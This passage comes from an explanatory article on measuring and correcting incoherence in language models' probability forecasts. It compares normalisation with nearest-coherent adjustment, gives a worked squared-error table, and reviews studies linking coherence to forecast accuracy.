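Another way to make the probabilities add up to 1 is to have the model compare the outcomes directly. Li and colleagues asked which of the three labels applied and normalised the token probabilities of the options. With an interface that returns only text, a researcher could ask how many times as likely one outcome is as another. If there are only two possible outcomes, an answer of "three times" gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

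Rescaling separate yes-or-no answers to add up to 1 doesn't reproduce the probabilities a model gives when it compares the labels directly. Jev's yes-or-no probability for a label differed from its probability in the three-way choice by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after Li and colleagues rescaled the yes-or-no answers. For Qwen's token probabilities, rescaling reduced the difference only from 0.131 to 0.085.

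A researcher can also adjust the original answers to the nearest coherent set. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave two neighbouring ranges of stock returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Raising each of the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes the three probabilities consistent. Andrews and Sarkar use the size of this correction as their measure of incoherence. It also equals the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities.

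The nearest coherent set of probabilities usually differs from the normalised one. Suppose a model gives an event 0.9 and its negation 0.3. Normalising gives 0.75 and 0.25, while the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the sum of the squared errors of both forecasts.

| Forecasts | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Normalised (0.75 and 0.25) | 0.125 | 1.125 |
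| Nearest coherent pair (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The nearest pair improves the total whatever happens, but normalising makes it worse if the event happens. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set, some coherent set has a better total whatever happens. The proof covers only the total. If the event happens, the forecast for the event itself gets worse, because it falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

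Making forecasts obey the rules of probability may not make them noticeably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that generates related questions, gets GPT-4o mini's forecasts for them and adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent with one another. The adjustments made the forecasts obey the targeted rules better, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency with other rules.

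### Coherent but wrong

Someone who knows nothing about the items can pass every check that Li and colleagues used by giving each of three labels a probability of one third and each negation two thirds. These answers are coherent but don't distinguish between items. GPT-4o mini's percentages for journal articles had much the same fault, since more than half of the replies were identical. A forecaster can also be coherent while being certain of something false.

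More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied about a hundredfold, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. In the experiments by Paleka and colleagues, the correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities predicted Brier score best, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. Violations of the negation rule predicted it poorly, with correlations as high as 0.67 on market questions but negative on news questions.

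Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, which would produce these correlations even if coherence didn't improve accuracy. Potash avoids this problem by comparing questions within each model. Larger contradictions went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

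A large contradiction is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show which number is more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was far from the probability calculated from its separate judgements, the calculated probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error.
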